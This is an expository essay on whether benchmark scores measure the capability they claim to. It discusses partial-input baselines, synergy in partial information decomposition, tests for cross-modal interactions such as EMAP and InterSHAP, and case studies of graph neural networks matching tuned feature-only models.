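# When simple baselines solve a benchmark: testing whether a dataset measures the intended capability

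## What does a benchmark score claim, and how can a simple baseline undermine it?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or examples with known correct answers, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers compare models by their scores, and readers take the scores as evidence of what the models can do. Many benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can combine separate information sources, such as a photograph and a question about it, a passage and a statement that may or may not follow from it, or a document and its links to other documents. Since the late 2010s, researchers in several fields have found that a model without one of these sources can score far above chance, and sometimes nearly as high as a model given all of them. When this happens, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model can combine the sources.

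### From a score to a capability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarking as a chain of decisions. Benchmark authors start with a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. The paper's example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The score is a count of matching answers, so any claim about reasoning is an inference from that count. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model's score can rise or fall with those skills too.

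Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score measures the capability people say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 conference papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers could count a mere suggestion that the design better captured what users want.

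The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score, so a benchmark is not valid or invalid in itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to AI by separating criteria, which one can measure directly, from constructs. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, if a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable support for the claim that it will also meet the criterion of answering linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker support for a claim about a construct, such as that the system has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

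Messick also named the fault most relevant here, "construct-irrelevant easiness". Stray clues in the items let some test-takers answer correctly without using the ability being tested, so their scores come out too high. The machine learning equivalent is a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer without the intended capability. Reading the items one by one will not reliably expose shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that such patterns appear only across the dataset as a whole, which is where a learning algorithm searches for them.

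The same benchmark score can fit several descriptions of what a model can do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions. Its success fits "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a supplied text" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions agree on every test item and differ only on new kinds of work, so adding more items of the same kind may not distinguish any of them. An easy way to test one of the narrower descriptions is with a baseline. Researchers can build a model that has only the narrower ability and see how high it scores.

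Comparing how benchmarks rank models can also reveal a mismatch. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This method does not show which part of the input is at fault, and it needs many models and benchmarks, while a baseline needs only one dataset.

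### A small citation network

Graphs make a convenient example because their two sources of information are easy to separate. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as counts of the words in a paper's abstract. The features are one source of information, and the structure, meaning the pattern of edges, is the other. In node classification, a model labels single nodes, for instance with each paper's research field. In graph classification, it labels a whole graph, for instance by predicting whether a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, is toxic.

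Suppose we describe three papers only by how often they use the words "query" and "neuron". Paper A uses each word once, so its features are (1, 1). It cites paper B, with features (4, 0), and paper C, with features (2, 0). The task is to assign each paper to a field, such as databases or neuroscience.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network. It multiplies its input numbers by learned weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over a few layers until it has one score per field. For paper A, its only input is (1, 1).

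A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node's representation from those of its neighbors. In one round of neighbor averaging it takes the mean of the neighbors' features, here (3, 0), and mixes that with the paper's own. An equal mix gives (2, 0.5), which leans clearly towards databases. In general, one round computes

$$h_i = \sigma\left(W_1 x_i + W_2 \cdot \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j + b\right)$$

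where $x_i$ stands for the features of node $i$ and $N(i)$ for its neighbors, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A second round brings in papers two citations away. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, work with a sum in place of the mean and note what happens when $W_2$ is zero: the neighbors drop out, and the network uses the features alone. A GNN of this form is therefore able to ignore the graph. Training may or may not lead it to do so.

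### Three kinds of baseline

Suppose a GNN trained on a large citation network assigns 88% of the test papers to the right field, and its developers present this as proof that it combines text with citations. (All the scores for this citation network are invented.) Three kinds of baseline can test different parts of this claim.

The crudest baselines ignore the input. They guess at random or always give the most common answer in the training data. If the largest field holds 30% of the papers, always choosing that field scores 30%. Comparing a model with this baseline tests whether the model has learned anything from its input, and real models do fail the test. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tried to predict people's answers on a five-point scale from first-person pictures of the places where they eat. Over six questions,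 the proposed model averaged 40.1%, compared with 20.5% for random guessing and 34.0% for the most common answer, which beat the model on two of the questions. This baseline matters more when the answers are more lopsided. In an illustration from *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), 70% of the responses about room temperature are "no change", so a classifier that always predicts "no change" would be right 70% of the time on data with the same mix.

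A partial-input baseline is a model from which researchers withhold at least one source of information that the task supposedly requires. In the procedure Feng and colleagues describe, researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the cut training items, and score it on the cut test set. For the citation network, the obvious choice is an MLP that receives the word counts but no citations, which makes it a feature-only baseline. Its score, say 86%, tests the claim that no model can do well on this benchmark without citations. A partial-input baseline need not be a small model. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the same language model, RoBERTa, with and without part of the text, so the two versions had the same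 design but received different information.

A simple model that receives the full input tests a claim about design instead. For the papers, it might be a linear classifier given each paper's word counts and the average word counts of its neighbors. If this also scored 88%, the benchmark would give no reason to prefer the GNN, though the citations might still be necessary. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports a similar test in network traffic classification, where a model identifies the kind of traffic from the packets sent. A nearest-neighbor method, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training cases, came close to the best published results on several datasets. On one of them, ISCXVPN2016, it clearly beat a published system that also used only the sequence of packets, but it fell short of the best system, which used the packets' contents as well. The best system's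 lead may therefore come as much from better information as from better design, and we can't separate the two from the scores alone.

### What 88, 86 and 30 support

The GNN has learned something from its input, since it scores 58 points higher than a model that always gives the same answer. Its 88% is also an accurate measure of how well it sorts papers like these into fields. A library that only wants its papers sorted has no reason to care how the model does it, and may prefer the cheaper model, which is almost as accurate.

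A model that used only word counts, with no citations, would get 56 of those 58 points. This undermines the claim about combining text with citations, and leaves only two points to justify using a graph architecture on this benchmark. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in popular datasets, where text alone, or a graph encoder alone, roughly matches language models that receive both.

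Whether the GNN's two-point lead over the MLP could be luck depends on how often each was right when the other was wrong. On a test set of 1,000 papers, two points is 20 papers. If the GNN was right on 20 papers that the MLP got wrong, and never the reverse, the gap is unlikely to be luck. If the GNN alone was right on 120 papers and the MLP alone on 100, the gap is the same size but could easily be luck. Even a dependable gap might come from a difference in size or tuning between the two networks, so a fairer comparison would retrain the same GNN with every edge removed.

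The 86% score also does not rule out that citations carry information about a paper's field. Papers tend to cite their own field, so a structure-only baseline, which receives the citations without the words, might score well too. A harder dataset would not necessarily be better. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) observe in *No Metric to Rule Them All* that low scores show a dataset is difficult for existing methods but reveal little about its quality. For example, short or garbled abstracts would lower every score without making the citations more useful.

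### What the dataset requires and what the model uses

The GNN may still be ignoring the citations, and the 86% can't settle whether it is. The feature-only baseline gives evidence about whether the dataset requires citations, not about whether a particular model uses them. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, the baseline is a different model with different training. Its success is therefore no evidence of how the full model works.

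To find out what the GNN relies on, one has to change its input without retraining it. Suppose someone rewires the citations at random, leaves the words unchanged, and runs the trained GNN again. If accuracy drops from 88% to 60%, the GNN was relying on citations, even though the MLP's 86% shows that the dataset hardly requires them. If its answers barely change, it was relying on the words.

To test whether a model uses one part of an input, Elazar and colleagues replace that part with the corresponding part of another item, chosen at random. They don't delete it, because a model trained only on complete inputs may behave oddly when part is missing, for that reason alone. One of the tasks they study is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. A random premise almost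 always leaves the hypothesis open, so a model that still answers "entailment" or "contradiction" after the swap has probably not used the premise. Across ten datasets in four tasks, they found that whether models ignored part of the input depended mainly on the data.

Srikanth and Rudinger show that the two questions can have opposite answers on the same items. On SNLI, a large inference dataset, RoBERTa scored 91% with both premise and hypothesis and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then picked items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the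 Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction", which is now wrong.

The full model, with no retraining, gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change. So it mostly used the premise on items chosen because a cruder model could get them right. For the change from "neutral" to "entailment", it gave the new answer in only 42% of cases, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. With 50 items for each kind of change, the figures are rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model uses the premise unevenly.

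A model can also lose marks on items that require a source it fails to use. It can even lose marks by using a source it does not need. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues built a dataset in which the labels depended only on node features and the edges were random. Their GNN scored 94.5% when it received the edges and 97.5% when they removed the edges and retrained it.

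## When does a task require two sources of information to be combined?

In the invented citation network, word counts alone scored 86% and word counts with citations scored 88%. Given these scores, the citations might repeat what the words already reveal, add information of their own, or matter only in combination with particular words. Information theory offers a way to distinguish these possibilities and measure each one.

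### Splitting information into parts

The mutual information between a source and the answer is the amount by which seeing the source reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the answer is a coin toss and the source always reveals it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the source has nothing to do with the answer, it is 0. With $X_1$ for the source and $Y$ for the answer,

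$$I(X_1;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_1)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty at the start and $H(Y \mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing $X_1$. The conditional version, $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$, measures what $X_1$ adds for someone who has already seen $X_2$.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources jointly reveal about the answer into four parts. Redundancy, $R$, is information that either source supplies alone. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, comes from one source and not from the other. Synergy, $S$, is available only from the two together. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, describe the decomposition as a class of definitions that all satisfy the same equations:

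$$R + U_1 = I(X_1;Y) \qquad R + U_2 = I(X_2;Y)$$

$$U_1 + S = I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) \qquad R + U_1 + U_2 + S = I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

A model that sees only $X_1$ gets the redundant part and the part unique to $X_1$. If the model already has $X_2$, adding $X_1$ contributes the part unique to $X_1$ and the synergy, because $X_2$ supplies the redundant part.

Subtracting $R + U_2$ from the total gives $U_1 + S$, so only three of these equations are independent, too few to determine the four values. The data determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the size of either. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts separately, and they disagree about how. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) points out that the uncontroversial axioms leave the choice open, and *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) still found no consensus.

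*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) gives one widely used definition. If two people bet on the answer, one seeing only $X_1$ and the other only $X_2$, then $X_1$ has unique information when the first person can expect to do better on some bet. The amount of this information, $U_1$, is the smallest value $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$ can take when each source's relation to the answer is held fixed and the relation between the two sources varies in every way consistent with that. The equations then give the remaining quantities.

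Under this definition, redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the answer, while synergy also depends on how the sources occur together. Two partial-input baselines, one for each source, therefore cannot show whether a dataset contains synergy. If both score at chance, a model given both sources is needed to determine whether the answer depends entirely on the combination or the labels are noise.

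### Four toy datasets

The smallest possible examples have two inputs and an answer, each 0 or 1. In the copy dataset, a fair coin toss decides the answer, and both inputs equal it. In the other three datasets, the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, and a rule determines the answer from them.

| Dataset | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ | Best accuracy, $X_1$ alone | Best accuracy, $X_2$ alone | Best accuracy, both |
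|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: $X_1 = X_2 = Y$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One input: $Y = X_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| XOR: $Y = 1$ if the inputs differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| AND: $Y = 1$ if both inputs are 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 100% |

A partial-input baseline can solve the copy dataset with either input, but it can solve the one-input dataset only with $X_1$. Researchers who tested $X_2$ alone would see 50% accuracy and might conclude that the task requires both inputs, so a thorough test needs a baseline for each input.

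In the XOR dataset, the two inputs together determine the answer, but either one alone provides no information about it. All the information is therefore synergy, which makes XOR the clearest case of a task that requires a model to combine its inputs. An artificial graph dataset called Twins splits a similar signal between features and edges.

In the AND dataset, the answer is 1 in one case out of four, so the initial uncertainty is 0.811 bits, which is less than a full bit because 0 is more likely than 1. The answer is always 0 when $X_1$ is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $X_1$ is 1. These two cases are equally common, so half a bit of uncertainty remains on average, and $X_1$ alone provides the other 0.311 bits. $X_2$ alone provides the same amount. Half a bit of uncertainty therefore also remains once $X_2$ is known, and learning $X_1$ removes all of it, so $U_1 + S = 0.5$.

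The two inputs relate to the answer in the same way, so neither bettor can have an advantage. This means there is no unique information under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, so redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits. The equations alone also allow zero redundancy, with 0.311 bits unique to each input and 0.189 bits of synergy. The choice of definition therefore changes the numbers even in a dataset with four possible items. Synergy must still be at least 0.189 bits, because a lower value would require negative redundancy.

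Real images and texts have far too many possible values for an exact calculation, so the quantities have to be estimated. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents two estimation methods, both of which recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.92 bits of synergy and 0.79 bits of redundancy for VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs. For MOSEI, where the task is to judge sentiment in videos of people talking, it reports 0.04 bits of synergy and 0.26 bits of redundancy. This contrast is plausible, because a question like "What color is the car?" has different answers for different photographs, while a speaker's words and face usually express the same mood. The exact figures are less trustworthy, because such estimates first sort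 the images and texts into a limited number of clusters, which can lose detail. A figure for a whole dataset can also hide variation within it, which *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) found in a survey of 23 visual benchmarks.

### Needing both inputs without needing an interaction

An additive model scores each source separately and sums the scores:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$$

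An additive model scores each source separately and adds the scores. It then gives one answer if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The model uses both sources, but neither source can change how the other affects the sum. For example, a given picture always adds the same amount to the score for "positive sentiment", whatever the caption.

An additive model solves AND perfectly by adding the two inputs and answering 1 if the sum is above 1.5. The possible sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so only the last gives a 1. A model that sees only one input can't beat the 75% it would get by always answering 0, and the decomposition assigns the task half a bit of synergy. So AND requires both inputs and contains synergy, but it does not require a model that can represent an interaction. This is possible because synergy is measured on the final label, which the model produces by applying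 a nonlinear threshold to the sum. Changing one input from 0 to 1 always raises the sum by 1, but it changes the label only if the other input is 1.

If a real benchmark worked like AND, a model would need both sources to solve it, but the benchmark could not show the value of an architecture that mixes them in complicated ways. Accuracy would also understate how informative each source is on its own. A baseline with $X_1$ alone is no more accurate than one that always gives the most common answer, although $X_1$ carries 0.311 bits of information about the answer. That information changes how confident the baseline can be. When $X_1$ is 0, it can be certain of the answer instead of 75% sure.

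XOR is the only one of the four datasets that no additive model can solve. If a positive sum means "1" and a negative sum means "0", the model needs $f_1(0) + f_2(1)$ and $f_1(1) + f_2(0)$ to be positive, and $f_1(0) + f_2(0)$ and $f_1(1) + f_2(1)$ to be negative. But the two positive sums contain the same four numbers as the two negative sums, so a positive total would have to equal a negative one, which is impossible. The best additive rule gets three of the four cases right, for example by answering 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

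Additive models look powerful here partly because the examples are so small. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that additive models can represent 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two bits, all except XOR and its opposite, XNOR. When they gave each source three bits and sampled more than 5 million random logical rules, additive models could not fit any of them perfectly.

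### Removing the interactions from a trained model

Comparing an additive model with a more flexible one is a natural test for interactions, but the flexible model may score higher for other reasons, such as better tuning or better processing of each source by itself. Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), needs only one trained model. It calculates the additive function closest to that model's outputs, which shows how much accuracy the model loses without its interactions.

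For a test set of $N$ texts, each with its image, the procedure starts by running the model on every text with every image, including pairs that don't belong together. This gives $N^2$ scores. For each original item, one then takes the average score of its text over all the images and the average score of its image over all the texts, and adds the two averages. Both of them include the model's general tendency to give high or low scores, so the last step is to subtract the grand mean, which is the average of all $N^2$ scores:

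$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

where $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the text and image of item $i$. When there are several possible answers, the same calculation applies to the score for each.

Suppose a model has learned XOR perfectly, and gives a score of +1 when the answer is 1 and −1 when it is 0.

| | $X_2 = 0$ | $X_2 = 1$ | Average |
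|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 0$ | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row averages, column averages and grand mean are all 0, so every new score is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. A score of 0 favors neither answer, so the projected model's accuracy falls from 100% to chance. For a model that has learned AND, the bottom right score is +1 and the other three are −1. The row averages are −1 and 0, as are the column averages, and the grand mean is −0.5. The new scores are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. All four have the right sign, so the accuracy stays at 100%.

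The XOR example also shows a limit of EMAP. The projection scores 50%, although some additive rule would score 75%, because EMAP finds the additive function closest to the model's outputs in squared error, not the most accurate one. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that this model's interactions were helping it, but not how well an additive model trained for the task could do.

Before applying EMAP to new tasks, Hessel and Lee checked that it lowers accuracy on tasks that require combining two sources. In artificial data whose label depended on the product of two hidden vectors, it reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. They also tested LXMERT, a network for images and text, on two datasets whose makers had balanced them to require both. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored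 23.4% and 18.1%, so the separate sources still helped a good deal.

They then examined seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way. The tasks used posts with an image and text from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, and included judging the author's intent, predicting popularity and classifying sentiment. On six of the seven, the best flexible model lost at most 0.2 points under EMAP, and on one of these it gained 0.4. On the seventh, which was about how a tweet's image relates to its text, the score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

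One of the sentiment tasks shows why comparing models is not enough to establish that a task requires interactions between sources. The best flexible model scored 80.9% and a linear additive model scored 76.1%, but the flexible model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed the interactions. Nearly all of its lead must therefore have come from how it used each source separately.

These results describe models from 2020, and Hessel and Lee do not conclude that the tasks lack useful interactions. The models may have had too little data to learn these interactions, or may have processed each source too crudely for them to appear.

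### Later measurements

More recent work often uses a related measure, InterSHAP. It compares a model's output when the model is given both sources, each source alone and neither, and reports the share of the output that comes from interaction. For an additive model the share is zero. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) adapted it to models that predict brain tumor patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity measurements. On artificial XOR data, the interaction share was 99.7%, as expected. On data from 575 patients, it was between 3.0% and 4.8% for four different architectures, including one designed to multiply the two sources. All four predicted survival better than models given one source. The patients' data therefore resemble AND more than XOR, in that both sources help but the models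 mostly add them.

There are two reasons for caution. The models combined the outputs of separate image and gene encoders, which may have hidden interactions that joint training would have captured. The measure also depends on how a source is removed. When Swift and colleagues replaced the missing source with zeros instead of the dataset average, one model's interaction share rose from 3.0% to 12.1%, probably because the zeros were unlike anything in its training data.

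Some researchers design training methods to encourage interactions and use InterSHAP to check the effect. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) presents its measurements on two datasets as evidence that a new training objective encourages interactions, and *MSCR* (2026) reports that another method raised the interaction share in three settings. A larger share means that interactions affect the output more, but it doesn't show whether they make the output more accurate.

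*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that groups of networks that each saw only one source did as well on a sarcasm dataset as the best networks that saw both, and groups of six or more did better. Yet sarcasm is a popular example of a task that needs an interaction between sources, because a speaker's tone can contradict the words. The networks that saw both sources joined them only at a late stage, so a design that mixes them earlier might still have an advantage.

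### Information that a model can use

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from a source, but a real model may learn much less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power could break the code and learn as much about the sender's plans as from the original text, while a real reader without the key would learn practically nothing.

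The paper therefore measures information relative to a class of models, $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) applies the measure to datasets. The $\mathcal{V}$-usable information in a source is the lowest average error that any model in the class can reach without the source, minus the lowest that any can reach with it. The error on one item is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so the result is in bits. In practice, one trains a model with the input and another with an empty input, and compares their errors on held-out items. If the class contains every possible model, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

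For the AND dataset, this comparison shows that $X_1$ provides information about the label, even though accuracy is 75% with or without it. Without any input, the best model gives "0" a probability of 75%. With $X_1$, it gives "0" a probability of 100% when $X_1$ is 0 and 50% when $X_1$ is 1. Adding $X_1$ gains 0.415 bits on the items where $X_1$ is 0, and 1 bit on the item where both inputs are 1. It loses 0.585 bits where $X_1$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 0, because the model is less sure of the correct answer. The average gain is 0.311 bits, which equals the mutual information.

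Adding models to a class cannot make its best model worse. The enlarged class therefore extracts at least as much information from a source as the original, as long as both can match the overall frequencies of the answers. This means that a weak probe, a partial-input baseline of limited ability, gives only a lower bound on the information in a source. Imperfect training lowers the estimate further. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on the inference dataset SNLI for too long, the measured information fell well before the accuracy did, because the models assigned lower probabilities to correct answers.

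Suppose each item in a benchmark has an irrelevant image and a text made of two bits, and the answer is the XOR of those bits. A linear text-only baseline extracts 0 bits of information about the answer and scores no better than chance, while a small neural network given the same text extracts the full bit and scores 100%. A researcher who tried only the linear baseline might conclude that the benchmark requires the image, even though answering only requires combining the two bits in the text.

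A weak probe makes a task look more synergistic than it is, because whatever the probe fails to extract from one source seems to come from the combination. A weak full model has the opposite effect, because it may miss real synergy. Measuring synergy therefore requires both a strong probe and a strong full model.

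## Why can a graph model score well on a benchmark that does not need the graph?

Several factors can let a GNN lead a benchmark that hardly requires edges. A node's features may already provide most of the information its neighbors would. The feature-only baseline may be weak, so the GNN may score higher only because it extracts information that the baseline missed. The new model may also have extra trainable parameters, which can raise its score regardless of what information they process. All of this has happened on widely used datasets, although some of the studies that showed it also have problems in their comparisons.

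The first warnings came from graph classification. In 2019, Luzhnica, Day and Lió compared an MLP that ignored the edges with published GNNs (*On graph classification, datasets & baselines*). On DD, a protein dataset, the MLP scored 80.2% and the best GNN, DiffPool, scored 81.2%. On Reddit-Multi-12k, a dataset of online discussion threads, the MLP scored 41.0% and DiffPool 47.1%, so the edges seemed to matter more there. The following year, Errica and colleagues found that a model without edges did best on two protein datasets, Proteins and Enzymes. That model also differed from the GNNs in design, which might have explained its better results. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues later ruled this out for one GNN by training it with and without the edges. It was more accurate without them on both datasets.

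### A baseline with the wrong settings

On Amazon Computers, a node classification benchmark, a well-tuned MLP matches the published score of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common GNN based on neighbor averaging. The nodes are products, an edge joins products that customers often buy together, and the features record words from reviews. The task is to assign each product to one of ten categories. Published tables gave 44.9% for an MLP and 82.6% for a GCN. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, searched thoroughly for better MLP settings, and their MLP also scored 82.6%. They repeated the search for six other datasets.

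| Dataset | MLP, as published | MLP, tuned | GCN, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 69.6% | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| PubMed | 74.2% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Cora | 61.6% | 69.4% | 81.3% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, both citation networks, the GNNs kept a substantial lead.

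The 44.9% goes back to *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018), which aimed to make comparisons fairer by giving every model the same search over settings. But the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer and reused them on the other datasets, so they never tuned the MLP for Amazon Computers. Logistic regression, a simpler model, scored 64.1% there with the same features. An MLP that falls 19 points short of logistic regression probably has poor settings, and its score is no guide to how informative the features are.

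### Which GCN score is the right comparison?

For the table above, Katsman and colleagues tuned only the MLP and copied the GNN scores from earlier papers, because tuning everything would have exceeded their computing budget. The GCN's 82.6% on Amazon Computers comes from Shchur and colleagues, who trained on 20 products per category, 200 in all. They used another 30 per category for validation, tested on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits. Katsman and colleagues do not state in their 2024 paper how they split the data for the tuned MLP. If their MLP trained on more labeled products than the GCN, the two scores are not comparable.

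The PubMed results hint that it did. The tuned MLP beat the copied GCN score there by eight points. In a separate experiment, Katsman and colleagues tuned their own GCN, and with all the features available it only tied with the MLP. Their GCN must therefore have scored about 87%, also some eight points above the copied score. Better tuning might explain part of that difference, but a larger training set would explain it more easily.

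That separate experiment also covered Amazon Computers. It is the fairest comparison available because the same people tuned both models on the same data. With all the features, the GCN stayed ahead by less than six points. That gap is not trivial, since a lead of five points would remove more than a quarter of the MLP's errors.

Petkar and colleagues report a much higher GCN score, 93.9%, on a dataset they call Computers. They took the settings from *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* and state only that they used fixed splits. So the tuned MLP is level with the GCN, less than six points behind or 11 points behind, depending on which GCN result is used. The evidence doesn't support the claim that an MLP matches a GCN on this dataset, but it does show that the published 38-point gap was badly misleading, because logistic regression closes half of it under the original conditions.

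Heavy tuning can also inflate a model's score. *Cluster Attention for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes this problem for experiments that use ten random splits of a single graph. A node in the test set of one split can be in the validation set of another, so choosing settings by average validation score partly tunes them on test nodes. The paper uses a single split for this reason.

### Features that make the neighbors redundant

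To find out why the MLP did so well, Katsman and colleagues made versions of Amazon Computers that kept the whole graph but only some of the 767 features. With 100 features, their GCN already scored above 85%, and the MLP was more than 30 points behind. Adding features improved the GCN slightly and the MLP a great deal, until the gap was under six points. On Cora, the gap stayed at 15 to 20 points with more than 600 features. On Coauthor CS, the MLP overtook the GCN at 5,000 of the 6,805 features.

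They conclude that the features "leak" information about the graph, but another explanation fits the same curves. A hundred words are noisy evidence of a product's category. If products bought together tend to belong to the same category, averaging over ten neighbors is like adding ten more sets of reviews, so the GCN can do well with few words per product. With 767 words, a product's own reviews are nearly enough for the MLP. Under this explanation, the added features help because they reveal more about the product's category, whether or not they describe its neighbors.

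Both explanations make the two sources largely redundant, in the sense of the information decomposition. They differ on whether the features predict the edges, which the experiment did not test on these datasets. The datasets also differ less than the main results suggest, since the gap on CiteSeer narrowed considerably too as features were added. There are more direct tests, such as RINGS, in which Coupette and colleagues perturb the features and the structure separately.

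### Fake news and star-shaped graphs

In graph classification, the shape of the graphs can make the edges redundant. Karn and Jensen (2025) examined two popular fake-news detection datasets, GossipCop and PolitiFact, in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*. In each graph, the root node is a news article, the other nodes are users who retweeted or replied to it, and the edges record those retweets and replies. The MLP baseline averages the features of all nodes in a graph and ignores the edges.

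The paper's text gives GossipCop scores of 93.87% for the MLP and 95.54% for GraphSAGE, another common GNN. Its results table gives 90.8% and 91.7%, with margins of error of three and two points. The gap is small either way, but the discrepancy between text and table matters for PolitiFact. There the best GNN, GCNFN, leads the MLP by less than two points in the text and by more than eight in the table. PolitiFact has only 314 graphs, and the margins of error for these two models are between five and eight points, so it is a poor dataset for settling the question.

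More than 75% of the nodes are one step from the root, so most of the graphs resemble stars. In a star, one round of neighbor averaging gives the root nearly the same result as the MLP's average over everyone who shared the article. The MLP's input omits the edges but includes which users belong to which article, and a star contains little other structure.

Karn and Jensen also rewired the edges at random, and accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90%. They appear to have retrained the models on the rewired graphs, which would make this evidence about the dataset and not about the original GNNs. When they shuffled the features among all the nodes instead, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell to chance, but a GCN still reached about 80%, so the graphs must carry some information about the label. Karn and Jensen suggest that this information lies in the graphs' size or density, which rewiring normally doesn't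 change. Accuracy may therefore depend on how many people retweeted, though it depends little on who retweeted whom.

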